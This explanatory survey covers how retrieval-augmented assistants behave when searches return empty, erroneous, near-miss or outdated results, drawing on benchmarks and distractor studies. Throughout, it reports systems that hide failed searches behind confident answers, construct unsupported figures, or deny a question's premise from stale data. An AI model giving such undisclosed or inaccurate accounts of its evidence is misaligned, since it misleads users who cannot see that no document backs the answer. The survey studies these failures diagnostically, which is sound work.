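# What search-augmented assistants do when retrieval comes back empty or off-target

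## How a search-augmented assistant works and how its searches fail

A search-augmented assistant is a language model that looks up documents before it answers a question. The documents may come from the open web, as when a chatbot searches for today's news, or from a private collection such as a company's handbooks or a hospital's records. Researchers call this method retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). It lets a model answer from material outside its training data and gives the user sources to check. When the lookup fails, the model still has to produce some kind of reply. The collection may hold no answer, the search software may break down, or the search may return a page on the right subject that lacks the fact the user wanted.

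### From question to answer

Before anyone asks a question, software cuts each document into short passages, called chunks, and an embedding model converts each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. When a question arrives, the embedding model converts it into a vector too, and a retriever ranks the chunks by how close their vectors are to the question's. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, built a system of this kind to resemble the ones companies run. In it, a second model reorders the best candidates by comparing each with the question, and the top few go to the language model that writes the answer.

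A model's context is the text it has available when it answers, and it is much smaller than the collection being searched. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) split 2,642 pages of a wiki about the video game Minecraft into 11,612 chunks and gave the model five of them per question, or about one chunk in 2,300. Anything else the model adds comes from its parametric knowledge, the information stored in its weights during training.

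On the web, the model often starts the search itself with a tool call, a request to outside software such as a search engine. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the documentation for web search in its Claude models, includes a sample request for the birth date of the mathematician Claude Shannon. The model announces a search, sends the query "claude shannon birth date", receives a Wikipedia page, and answers with a citation that contains the page's address, title and up to 150 characters of its text. A single fact typically takes one to three searches, and a comparison can take ten or more. Developers can also supply a company's own documents as search results, and the model cites them in the same way as web pages.

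### Why an empty result is rare

A keyword search returns nothing if no document contains the word. A similarity search measures distance from the query, so there is always a nearest chunk, however far away it is. According to Microsoft's *Create a vector query in Azure AI Search*, the manual for a commercial search service, a vector query always returns as many results as the developer asked for, even if the query is off-topic or nonsensical, provided the collection holds that many documents. The default is 50 results.

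The obvious remedy is to discard results that score below a cutoff, but the cutoff is hard to choose. A sample response in the manual lists pages on Azure Search, Azure Application Insights and Azure Media Services, with scores of 0.800, 0.789 and 0.787. The manual's example cutoff of 0.8 would keep the first page and drop the other two, which score only about 0.01 lower. These figures are illustrative, but they don't show where good matches end.

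Microsoft also suggests adding keyword search, an approach called hybrid retrieval, but warns that score cutoffs work poorly with hybrid queries. The usual way to merge the two result lists scores each chunk by its position in each list, so the top chunk in a list of irrelevant results gets the same score as the top chunk in a list of good ones.

When a collection lacks the answer, a search usually returns poor matches rather than an empty list. Thakur and colleagues saw this with 300 questions about Minecraft features added after the cutoff date of their copy of the game's wiki. Each question opened with a short scene from the game, which a model had written from passages in that copy. For 71.3% of the questions, the five retrieved chunks included at least one of the passages used to write the scene, which fitted the scene but contained nothing about the missing fact.

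Retrievers also miss answers that are in the documents they search. For 700 further questions that the wiki could answer, the five retrieved chunks included the one with the answer only 91.0% of the time. A model given only those five chunks has no direct way to tell whether the retriever missed the answer or the wiki lacks it.

Some searches fail because of problems already in the stored text when the user asks a question. In one of Leung and colleagues' examples, the software had split a document just after the sentence stating that a travel firm, Sunrise Holidays, introduced an online booking platform in April 2019. The retriever returned the text after the split, and the system replied that the platform was "not specified". In another example, the passage explaining why the Philippines gets so many typhoons referred to it only as "the country", and the retriever missed the passage.

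### Six failures of one search

Suppose a company changed its parental leave rules on 1 July 2026, and an employee asks its assistant how much leave someone who joined after that date gets. (The company and its numbers are invented.) The company's document collection can fail the employee in six ways.

| Failure | What the parental-leave search brings back |
|---|---|
| No results | An empty list, because the search covers only a folder for 2026 policies and nobody has put anything in it |
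| Tool error | A timeout message from the document system |
| Irrelevant text | The rules on parking permits for new staff |
| Near-miss passage | The current leave page for people who joined before 1 July 2026, with an entitlement of 16 weeks |
| Stale document | The 2024 handbook, with 12 weeks for everyone, which was correct until the rules changed |
| Partial answer | The first page of the new policy, with 20 weeks, but not the page on how many of those weeks are paid |

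The top two rows look alike to a user but mean different things. An empty list is weak evidence that the collection lacks the answer, while an error is no evidence about the collection because the search never finished. Anthropic's software returns an empty list when a search has no matches and an error code when a search fails, for instance because the model has used up its allowance of searches or the query was too long. Even when a search fails, the overall reply carries the web's standard code for success, so a developer who checks only that code will miss the failure.

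A near-miss passage is on the right subject but does not contain the answer. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question about which famous laboratory had the room 404 that supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. One passage names CERN, the European physics laboratory. Another explains that a 404 error means the server cannot find the page, perhaps because of a typing mistake or a deleted file. The second passage is highly relevant but useless for answering the question, because it does not name the laboratory.

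A stale document is harder to catch because it does contain an answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines sufficient context as text that supports a definite and plausible answer, whether or not that answer is true. The 2024 handbook would meet that definition, and its wording may give no sign that the rules have changed.

Partial answers mislead when the system does not disclose what is missing. Leung and colleagues asked their system what sentences a court had given two defendants, M. Cooper and Y. Nelson. The retrieved text covered both cases but lacked Nelson's sentence, and the system gave Cooper's four years without mentioning Nelson. In another case, they asked whether H. Price or G. Torres had the longer sentence. The system disclosed that it had no sentence for Price, but still concluded that Torres, with four years, had the longer one. That conclusion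 did not follow without Price's sentence, which was eight years.

### Six ways to respond

An assistant whose search has gone wrong has six options:

- answer from the evidence, as far as the evidence goes;
- answer from memory, that is, from parametric knowledge, and tell the user so;
- answer from memory or a guess without mentioning that the search failed, which is an undisclosed fallback;
- search again, with other words or in another place;
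- ask the user for a missing detail, such as which country's office they work in;
- abstain, meaning decline to give a definite answer because the evidence is lacking. (Declining a harmful request is a separate matter.)

Which of these is reasonable depends on the failure and the question. If a search for Claude Shannon's birth date times out, an answer from memory is probably right, and the assistant can be honest by briefly noting that the search failed. Memory is nearly useless for the parental-leave question, because a private company's rules from July 2026 are unlikely to be in any training data. What looks like memory will be a guess based on what companies typically offer.

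After the tool error, a bad reply would be "New employees receive 16 weeks of parental leave." It is fluent and specific, and the employee cannot see that it isn't based on any document. A good reply would be "I couldn't reach the HR documents just now, so I haven't been able to check the policy. Please try again shortly, or ask HR." With the near-miss passage, the bad reply can be word for word the same, but it is more convincing because it can cite a real page. A good reply gives the page's figure and says whom it applies to: "The leave page I found gives 16 weeks, but it covers only people who joined before 1 July 2026. I found nothing about later joiners, so HR would need to confirm your entitlement."

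When the retrieved documents don't contain an answer, a system can construct an elaborate one without disclosing that it has done so. Leung and colleagues asked for the total liabilities of a firm called Artistic Creations at the end of 2019. Their documents did not contain the figure, so the correct response was that the system could not answer. Instead, the system took $150 million, subtracted an acquisition, a financing round and an investment, added a restructuring, and arrived at $85 million.

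Thakur and colleagues describe a subtler failure, which they call premise denial. One of their questions asks how many armor points copper horse armor gives a horse. The answer is four, but the item entered the wiki in July 2025, after their copy ended, and the retrieved pages listed only leather, iron, gold and diamond armor. Gemma 4 31B replied that the context did not contain the answer. Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armor is not a recognized item and so gives zero points, then offered the figure for golden armor in case the user had meant that. Llama 3.3 70B answered eight without retrieval but abstained when given the retrieved pages.

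The premise denial is a confident claim about the world, based on an out-of-date wiki, though it is easy to mistake for caution. In the parental-leave case it would be "There is no separate rule for people who joined after 1 July 2026," which an employee might well believe. Leung and colleagues' system made a similar error when they asked how much a company had raised in December 2018. The documents did not cover this, but the system replied that the company had raised nothing.

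### Questions no source can answer, and questions this collection cannot

The question "How much parental leave will the company offer in 2040?" has no answer anywhere, so searching again is pointless, and a careful model could decline without searching at all. The question about people who joined after 1 July 2026 has an answer that somebody in HR knows, but it isn't in the collection. In that case the assistant has to judge the documents it retrieved, and a useful reply tells the employee where else to look. Researchers call both kinds of question unanswerable, so it is easy to mistake results about one for results about the other.

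The early tests concerned gaps in the documents. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the Text Retrieval Conference, a series of contests for search systems. NIST's *Overview* explains that the organisers of the 2001 question-answering contest stopped guaranteeing that the collection held an answer, and systems could return "NIL" to indicate that it held none. NIST's *Main Task* (2002) lists 49 questions whose correct response was "NIL". Settling that list took some work, because contestants found answers in the collection to certain other questions for which NIST's assessors had found none.

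Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, reduced the collection to one paragraph. For SQuAD 2.0, a reading test for machines, they paid people to write 53,775 questions that a given paragraph could not answer, each with a tempting wrong answer in the text. For example, one question asks for the name of a 1937 treaty on whale hunting, which the paragraph mentions but does not name, and the tempting wrong answer is the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940, mentioned soon after. The best system they tested scored 66.3 out of 100, against 89.5 for people and 48.9 for a program that always abstained. About half of all wrong answers to the unanswerable questions, by both people and machines, exactly matched the tempting answers in the text.

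*Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (Asai and Choi, 2020) notes that several models had passed the human score on that test by January 2021. Questions from people who wanted to know the answer were harder. One leading system could tell answerable from unanswerable questions 94% of the time on SQuAD 2.0, while another did so about 83% of the time on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, each paired with one Wikipedia page.

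Asai and Choi then had people re-examine 800 of these real questions, in six languages, that earlier annotators had marked unanswerable. Of the 450 from Natural Questions, about half were valid questions paired with a page where no single paragraph answered them. Another 41% were too vague or rested on a false premise, and for the remaining 8% the page did contain the answer. Three quarters of the answers the annotators found to the simple factual questions came from outside Wikipedia.

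The same pattern appears in privacy policies, which are more like a company handbook. For *Question Answering for Privacy Policies* (2019), experts sorted 573 questions that the policy in question did not answer. Of the clear and relevant ones, 95.7% were questions that a reader could reasonably expect a privacy policy to answer.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023) tests models on questions that have no answer. Three analysts judged 2,858 candidates from websites such as Quora, and the researchers kept the 1,032 that all three considered unanswerable. Recognising such a question is a different skill from noticing that a leave policy covers the wrong group of employees, and the test does not measure the latter.

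In *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Peng, Choubey and colleagues (2024) add another reason why feeding general questions of this sort to a RAG system does not close the gap. Such questions have little to do with the system's documents, so the system often declines merely because the search found nothing relevant. They instead extract key phrases from the collection, gather recent news on the same subjects, write questions from the news, and keep only those that no related passage in the collection answers. They treat these "out-of-database" requests as a separate category from false premises, missing details and nonsense such as "How do I turn purple into time?"

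## How irrelevant and near-miss passages change the answer

An off-target passage can cause a model to give a wrong answer when it would otherwise have been right, or to answer when it would otherwise have declined. Researchers knew before 2023 that distracting sentences could mislead question-answering programs. That year, one team tested large language models for the same problem on arithmetic, with no search involved.

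### Irrelevant sentences in arithmetic problems

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, took 100 school problems that a model could already solve and added one irrelevant sentence to each. In one problem, Maria buys soap at $8 a bar, each bar lasts two months, and the question is what she will spend in a year. The answer is $48, for six bars. The researchers added that Maria's neighbor buys new shampoo and moisturizer every ten months. With one style of prompt, the model treated the ten months as the life of Maria's soap and got $960. With another, it ignored the neighbor's number but wrongly multiplied $8 by twelve to get $96.

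"Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context" (Shi et al., 2023) tested two OpenAI models on 100 grade-school math problems and on 4,000 versions of them with an irrelevant sentence added. With a prompt that showed one problem solved step by step, code-davinci-002 solved 95% of the original problems but only 72.4% of the altered versions. text-davinci-003 fell from 80.0% to 68.4%. code-davinci-002 solved every altered version for just 6 of the 100 problems.

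Accuracy was 80.7% when the added sentence was about something unrelated to the problem, such as a person's shoe size, and 63.1% when it was close to the problem's subject. The size of the number in the sentence made less difference.

Telling the model it could ignore irrelevant information raised accuracy from 72.4% to 77.8%. Taking the most common of 20 answers raised it to 88.1%. School problems rarely contain a useless sentence, so some of the drop may occur because the model treats every sentence as relevant, which is reasonable for such problems. It is much less reasonable for retrieved passages, because a similarity search nearly always returns something, even when nothing relevant exists.

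### When retrieval makes answers worse

Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test with real search results in *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*. They gave Llama-2-13B, an open model from Meta, questions from five datasets. The model answered with no passage, with the top Google result, or with a random passage (the top result for another question in the same dataset). They also tried a filter, explained below the table. Scores run from 0 to 100, and the scoring rule differs between datasets.

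| Question set | No passage | Top result | Top result, filtered | Random passage | Random passage, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (real searches) | 29.6 | 40.6 | 37.0 | 22.0 | 29.4 |
| 2WikiMQA (facts in several steps) | 32.0 | 53.1 | 39.0 | 17.5 | 32.0 |
| Bamboogle (facts in several steps) | 47.4 | 62.7 | 55.2 | 26.3 | 47.4 |
| StrategyQA (common sense) | 65.6 | 59.6 | 66.2 | 52.7 | 65.6 |
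| Fermi (rough estimates) | 27.7 | 25.6 | 27.4 | 13.8 | 27.7 |

Adding the top search result raised scores on the three sets of factual questions but lowered them on the other two. One of those two, StrategyQA, includes the question of whether Arnold Schwarzenegger could deadlift an adult black rhinoceros, which no web page is likely to answer. Random passages lowered scores on all five sets. They also hurt a larger model, Llama-2-70B, whose score on Natural Questions fell from 38.4 without retrieval to 31.0.

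Some of this damage came from the system's method of splitting complicated questions into smaller ones and searching for each. When given random passages, it never reached an answer to 37.0% of the 2WikiMQA questions, usually because it got stuck in a loop.

The filter has the system answer each question twice, once with the passage and once from memory. A small separate model then estimates the probability that the passage entails the first answer, meaning that anyone who accepts the passage should accept the answer too. If the probability is at least 0.5, the system keeps the first answer. Otherwise, it uses the one from memory.

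For example, a search for who plays Jason on the soap opera General Hospital returned a page about Jason Gerhardt, an actor known for playing Cooper Barrett. That page doesn't entail any answer to the question, so the system should discard it and fall back on its memory, which contains the correct answer, Steve Burton.

The filter removed nearly all the harm from random passages, but it also discarded good ones. On 2WikiMQA, this removed two thirds of the gain from searching. Yoran and colleagues examined up to 25 such cases per question set. In about half, the filter had made a mistake. In at least a third of the others, the answer was right but the passage alone did not entail it, in part because models can combine a passage with knowledge from training.

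Falling back on memory also works only for questions the model can answer from memory. For the parental-leave question in the previous section, the second answer would be a guess. Unless the developer adds a notice, the employee would not know that the system had discarded the passage, so this would be an undisclosed fallback.

Later systems keep the idea but judge passages differently. *Towards Adaptive Memory-Based Optimization for Enhanced Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) has a language model decide whether a passage contains a clear and unambiguous answer, so the system doesn't need to write an answer first. *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that filtering raised the share of useful documents from under half to about three quarters when the unwanted ones belonged to other questions. Passages that asserted a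 plausible wrong answer were harder to remove, though filtering still improved the answers. Averaging three judgments of a document's quality did not reliably improve on a single judgment.

### Why near misses do more harm

In Yoran and colleagues' tests, random passages did more damage than low-ranked search results. Low-ranked results often contain the answer, so this doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that near misses are worse. On Natural Questions, the filter gave a high entailment score to 21.2% of the low-ranked results, compared with 0.6% of the random passages.

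A fair comparison of near-miss and random passages needs near misses that definitely lack the answer. In *The Power of Noise*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024) gave models the passage with the answer, then added other passages. For a question about the color of Napoleon's horse, their example of a near miss is a passage about the color of Joséphine de Beauharnais's horse. Llama-2-7B answered 56.4% of questions correctly with the right passage alone, 42.8% with one near miss added, and 48.6% with one random passage added. For Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, a near miss lowered accuracy from 44.4% to 42.3%, and a random passage raised it slightly.

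A near-miss passage probably misleads the model by supplying a wrong answer of the right type, such as a color or a date. Yoran and colleagues examined errors on Natural Questions and found that the wrong answer appeared in the passage in 77% of cases with low-ranked results, compared with 37% with random ones.

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, turned this into a score for individual passages. They show a model a question and a passage without the answer, and tell it to decline if the passage doesn't answer the question. The distracting effect (DE) is the probability that the model fails to decline:

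DE(q, p) = 1 − P(decline | q, p)

A passage's score is the probability that the model answers rather than declines when it sees the question and the passage. One question asks which movie has the song "On the Road Again". The answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*. A passage written to distract the model says it is a popular misconception that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. This passage scores 0.968 for Llama-3.2-3B, so the model declines with probability 0.032. Another passage, about other Willie Nelson songs in films, scores 0.023, so the model declines with probability 0.977. For the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, the misconception passage scores only 0.043, so that model declines with probability 0.957.

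The formula does not compare the model's behavior with and without a passage. It also counts a model as distracted if it ignores the instruction and answers correctly from memory. Amiraz and colleagues therefore use it mainly to rank passages for the same question.

The score also predicts harm when the right passage is present. Across seven open models, adding a passage that scored above 0.8 to the right one cut accuracy by about 6 to 11 percentage points. For Llama-3.3-70B, accuracy was 81.1% with the right passage alone, 80.1% with a weak distractor added and 75.2% with a strong one. The same passages also tended to distract different models, so switching models would not necessarily help.

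*MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond to passages that are true but apply to a different case, such as one giving California's minimum wage for 2016 when the question asks about 2015. Six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions that included the option "Insufficient information". On questions a model had answered correctly without any passage, the misleading passage alone made it switch to the wrong figure 29.3% of the time. When the right passage was also present, it switched only 0.9% of the time.

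That last number is far smaller than the losses Amiraz and colleagues found, probably because the test was easier. The passages were short claims that stated their year or place outright, and the models already knew the answers. Even so, when Wang and colleagues asked directly whether a misleading passage applied to the question, the models recognised the mismatch only 62.4% of the time. In 20.3% of the cases where they did recognise it, they still chose the wrong figure when they had only that passage. Telling the models to use only applicable passages roughly halved the switching, mainly because they declined to answer more often, and it lowered accuracy even when the right passage was present.

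Extra text makes answers worse even when it isn't a near miss. *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (2026) reports that Phi-2's score fell from 52.5 with the right passage alone to 24.5 with 19 near misses added. Replacing 15 of the 19 with passages from far down the ranking raised the score only to 30.5. The four remaining near misses may explain part of the remaining gap, but the amount of text probably explains much of it.

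A few near misses can cause most of the loss in accuracy. In *The First Drop of Ink* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B answered 87.0% of questions correctly in a very long context filled with easy distractors. Accuracy fell to 72.5% when a tenth of the distractors were near misses, and to 62.5% when 80% were. It was only 3.5 points higher at 40% near misses than at 80%, so a filter has to catch nearly all of them to help much.

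### Better retrievers find better decoys

A passage that reaches the top of a retriever's ranking without containing the answer must closely resemble one that does contain it, so the language model may make the same mistake as the retriever. Amiraz and colleagues found that higher-ranked irrelevant passages were more distracting. Adding a reranker, a second model that reorders the best candidates, raised the average distracting effect of the irrelevant passages in the top positions.

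Cuconasu and colleagues also tried ADORE, a retriever trained partly on near misses so that it would learn to tell them from real answers. The near misses it still retrieved lowered Llama-2-7B's score more than those from their usual retriever did, the opposite of what they had hoped. With one near miss beside the right passage, the model scored 40.7% using ADORE and 42.8% using the usual retriever. With four, it scored 36.3% and 38.0%.

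A good retriever is still better than a bad one because it finds the right passage more often. The danger arises when the collection can't answer the question, because a better retriever then returns passages that look more relevant but still don't contain the answer.

Training can make models more resistant to distracting passages, but the result depends on what the training rewards. Amiraz and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on highly distracting passages. On Natural Questions, when no retrieved passage contained the answer, the model's accuracy rose from 12.8% to 32.0%. The extra correct answers came from its memory. The model had learned to ignore bad passages, which is useful, but the score gave no credit for declining to answer or telling the user that the search had failed.

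### The dispute over random documents

Cuconasu and colleagues' work became well known for finding that random documents sometimes helped. With the right passage placed next to the question, adding four random documents raised the accuracy of MPT, another small open model, from 21.5% to 29.3%. Llama-2-7B rose from 56.4% to 58.6% with 14 random documents, although one or two had lowered its score. Adding random documents to ordinary search results raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 18.7% to 25.3%, a relative gain of about 35%. Reddit posts and strings of random words also helped.

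Researchers have suggested, but do not claim to have shown, that a model's attention can settle too narrowly on a few words and that random text spreads it out again.

*The Powerless Noise* (Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the gains and traced them to the test setup. The original prompt asked for at most five tokens (words or pieces of words) and told the model to reply "NO-RES" if no document held the answer. The software also cut replies off after 15 tokens. Mazuryk and colleagues used each model's normal chat format, removed the five-token limit and the "NO-RES" option, and allowed 100 tokens. The table shows accuracy with the right passage alone and with 14 random documents added.

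| Model | Original prompt, right passage alone | Original prompt, 14 random added | Revised prompt, right passage alone | Revised prompt, 14 random added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 60.9% | 61.0% | 81.3% | 78.9% |
| Llama 3 | 14.6% | 67.9% | 87.0% | 85.1% |
| Mistral | 75.9% | 72.4% | 85.7% | 84.4% |
| Falcon 3 | 71.3% | 68.6% | 85.7% | 83.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 59.6% | 52.3% | 87.1% | 86.8% |

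With the original prompt and only the right passage, 73.6% of Llama 3's replies contained placeholder text, such as a blank line followed by a note to extract at most five tokens. Adding random documents made these malformed replies less common, so accuracy rose sharply even though the model was no better at reading. With the revised prompt, adding random documents lowered every model's accuracy by 0.2 to 2.6 points.

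With a second revised prompt, which told models to say when they were unsure, Qwen2.5 still gained about two points from random documents. Mazuryk and colleagues also tested the revised prompts only with the right passage present. They reproduced the 35% gain on ordinary search results using Llama 2 and the old prompt, so nobody has shown whether the gain holds with a better prompt. Still, there is little reason to add random documents to a modern system.

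The revised prompt includes no instruction to decline, which is a drawback for anyone interested in failed searches. Every model scored lower with the version that allowed "unsure". Given only the right passage, Llama 3 scored 80.2% with that version and 87.0% with the revised prompt.

In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) examined how unrelated text affects the internal workings of five older open models. They had the models complete "The capital of Germany is" and measured the score for "Berlin" before the model converts its scores into probabilities. Putting "Computers are useful" in front lowered the score by 1.1. If the scores for all other words stayed the same, that would cut the odds of "Berlin" to about a third of their original value. One random word lowered the score by only 0.2.

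The models' internal information about Germany was intact. Accuracy fell partly because a small set of attention heads, the components that carry information between words, shifted some of their attention to the irrelevant sentence and contributed less to the right answer. Blocking about ten of these heads from attending to the added text recovered 57% of the accuracy lost to distractors on four other tasks.

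The sentence "The capital of France is Paris" raised the score for "Berlin" by 1.8. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) describes a similar effect in Llama-3.1-8B. Asked to complete a sentence about the language people speak in Argentina, the model favoured "love" and "football" until it was given a sentence about Russians speaking Russian. Related text can help by showing what type of answer fits. A clearly worded question makes that help less necessary, but the passage can still supply a wrong answer.

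### What remains in newer models

Near misses still caused large losses in some strong 2025 models. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on questions that require facts from several documents. On one set, it scored 84.0 without distractors, 81.0 with a random document and 33.0 with a near miss. On another set of search questions, its score fell only from 65.6 to 64.0. DeepSeek-R1 did worse with random documents than with near misses on the first set, scoring 41.0 and 63.3 respectively. A language model wrote the near misses to suit each question, so they may have been more misleading than what a search engine would find.

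Some small models now reason correctly despite irrelevant statements of the kind Shi and colleagues used. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), Qwen3.5-9B solved every deduction problem even with 128 irrelevant rules added, but DeepSeek-R1 14B's accuracy fell to 65% with 64.

*VELD-QA* (2026), a test on long documents with charts and other visual material, provides the most direct evidence on the leading models of late 2026. It compares a model's score when given exactly the right pages with its score when given the top three search results. When those results included every page needed, GPT-6 Astra and the Claude models lost only 1.9 to 4.2 points, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, lost 19.9. In 87% of such errors by the Gemini 2.5 models, the model cited the right page but took the wrong value from it.

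GPT-6 Astra and the Claude models lost 35 to 39 points when the search missed a page the question needed. So for the newest models, extra pages do little harm as long as the answer is among them, and most of the loss comes from the search missing the answer. The point losses don't show how often these models declined to answer and how often they took a plausible number from the wrong page.

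## When the documents found are out of date

A search can also return a stale document, such as the 2024 handbook in the parental-leave example.

An assistant can give an out-of-date answer because it relies on an old document, or because it finds a current one but still repeats what it learned in training. Better ranking can help with the first problem by moving old documents down the list of results. It doesn't fix the second, because the model already has the current document in its context.

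### One search about PayPal's chief executive

Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, give an example from GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model that they ran with OpenAI's own web search. The prompt gave the date, 8 August 2026, and asked whether it was accurate that "Alex Chriss is the CEO of PayPal". The model ran one search, restricted to PayPal's main website, for Chriss's name and the words "CEO PayPal leadership". It received 18 results, opened none, and confirmed the claim, citing an outdated article on PayPal's site.

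PayPal (2026) announced on 3 February that Enrique Lores would become chief executive on 1 March and that Jamie Miller, the chief financial and operating officer, would fill in until then.

The query probably made the mistake more likely. It contained the old name, which favors pages written while Chriss was in charge, and PayPal had put its announcement on a newsroom site with a different address. It's hard to say which of the two failures this was, because the user's claim, the cited article and probably the model's memory all pointed to Chriss. A search for PayPal's chief executive without a name would have been a better check.

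### Answering from snippets

Search engines show each link with a snippet, a short extract from the page. To find out how often models answer from snippets alone, Walters and colleagues collected 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026, the latest training cutoff that any of the models' developers had reported. The facts include 62 changes to drug labels, 52 financial facts, 47 athletes who changed clubs and 43 deaths. Each fact has an old value and a current one, so an out-of-date answer is easy to recognise.

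Luna was first tested with its own live search. Luna and five open models then received the same fixed list of ten results for each fact. One of the open models was run both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The list always included a page with the current answer, and the models could open pages and search within them.

Luna opened no page in 53.6% of 1,747 episodes with its own search, but in 9.9% with the fixed lists. Across models using the fixed lists, the share of episodes with no page opened ranged from 2.6% for gpt-oss-120b to 76.0% for qwen3-8b, the smallest model. How often a model opens no page therefore depends on the search tool as well as the model.

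Most answers were still right. On plain questions such as "Which club does Bernardo Silva play for?", accuracy with the fixed lists ranged from 85.8% to 95.4%, excluding replies in which the model declined to answer. Luna scored 91.8% with those lists and 93.5% with its own search, where it read far less, so reading more pages does not guarantee better answers.

Models gave stale answers more often when they had not opened a page. With the fixed lists, 6.4% of answers were stale when the model had opened no page, compared with 1.3% when it had opened a page and cited it. For sports questions put to the open models, the figures were 20.2% and 2.1%, although the second figure is one answer out of 48. Part of this gap may come from differences between the models, since qwen3-8b skipped reading most often and also had the lowest accuracy.

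Conflicting snippets explain some of the trouble with sports. For 72% of the athletes, at least one snippet contained the new club, and for 70% at least one contained the old club, so a model that reads only snippets often has to choose between the two. For drug labels, the problem was that the snippets contained the new clause for only 8% of the facts.

Another experiment gives better evidence that reading matters. The researchers asked three models whether 50 players who had changed clubs still played for their former clubs. The table shows how often the models wrongly said yes. The totals vary because the researchers left out empty replies.

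| What the model had | gemma-4-31b | gpt-oss-20b | qwen3-8b |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 25 of 50 | 5 of 30 | 1 of 50 |
| Search results, with pages it could open | 14 of 50 | 11 of 47 | 16 of 49 |
| The player's current Wikipedia page in the prompt | 0 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 8 of 49 |

Putting the page in the prompt nearly eliminated the error for two models. Gemma had never opened a page when it had to search for one. Qwen3-8b agreed with the old claim far more often with search results than with no evidence, which may be because some snippets named the old club. Even with the right page in the prompt, it was wrong about one time in six.

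Full pages also worked better than snippets in older work. *DailyQA* (Cheng and Dou, 2025) tests models on facts that Wikipedia editors had just changed, such as LeBron James's career points. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, answered 13.9% correctly without searching, 28.6% with snippets, 49.2% with the text of the pages, and 51.3% with the most relevant chunks of those pages. The commercial search service Perplexity answered about half of the science and technology questions correctly. *FreshLLMs* (2023), which introduced an earlier test of changing facts, had only 600 questions, all written by hand.

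A developer could have the software open the top results automatically, but pages take up room in the model's context. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) reports that during long searches, snippets filled 66% to 85% of the context and opened pages only 2% to 16%. Removing duplicate snippets and old ones the model has already used would make room for more pages.

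Citations did little to protect users from outdated answers. When Walters and colleagues asked for sources, the page cited for the claim contradicted 27 of the 33 outdated answers and 6 of the 694 current ones. A user who clicked the link would often have found the right answer, but not in the PayPal case, where the cited article was itself out of date.

These error rates may be lower than those in ordinary chat because most of the prompts required the reply to end with a fixed answer line, usually with "cannot verify" as one of the choices. In a separate check without search, adding that line reduced Luna's agreement with false claims by 17.5 percentage points compared with free prose. The line is therefore a simple remedy, but the check doesn't show how much it helps when the model can search.

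### When the model keeps its old answer

The simplest reason an assistant answers from memory is that it didn't search. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), an article from a journalism research center at Columbia University, describes one such case. Hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, the magazine Wired asked ChatGPT about the capture, and ChatGPT said it had not happened. When CJR's researchers asked the same question two days later, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly.

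OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so CJR blames the software that decides when to search. Perplexity's reply to Wired was worse in one respect, because it also suggested that any reports of the capture came from misinformation. As in the Minecraft example, the assistant denied the question's premise, but this time the question was about a major news event.

A model usually follows a document it receives. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested six then-current models on 1,294 questions, with documents that were either correct or had an altered answer. When only the document was right, the models used its answer 79% to 90% of the time and kept their own wrong answer 4% to 7% of the time. When the model's own answer was right and the document's was wrong, GPT-4o still adopted the document's answer 61% of the time, compared with 31% for Claude Opus.

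The models were more likely to reject a document when its answer was far from their own, or when they were confident in their own answer. In one example, GPT-4o's own answer for the maximum daily dose of an antipsychotic drug was 20 mg. It accepted 45 mg when a document gave that figure, but rejected 300 mg. A model can easily accept an outdated figure in the same way, because the figure was once correct and is rarely implausible.

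Earlier experiments gave conflicting results on whether models usually follow their memory or the documents when the two disagree. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) attributes much of the difference to the quality of the test passages. When researchers only swapped one name for another, the passage often became incoherent and models tended to keep their own answer. Another team used fluent passages, and models followed them 96% of the time.

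The conference keynote text *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models were less likely to change their answers to match a passage when the fact changes over time or is disputed. A fact's changeability was a better predictor of this than how well known it was. If that holds for current assistants, they are least likely to accept retrieved information about the facts for which people most need a search.

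Walters and colleagues studied how old and new answers compete inside three open models. They used the logit lens, a method that converts the intermediate state at each of a model's layers into scores for possible next words. The researchers gave each model a short fact sheet that stated a player's old club, then asked for the player's current club. They compared the scores with and without the player's up-to-date Wikipedia page in the prompt.

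Anthony Gordon, one of the players, had moved from Newcastle United to Barcelona. At a late layer of qwen3-8b, adding the page to the prompt raised Barcelona's score by 15.59 and lowered Newcastle's by 5.96, and the model answered Barcelona. Given the same prompt, gpt-oss-20b answered Newcastle.

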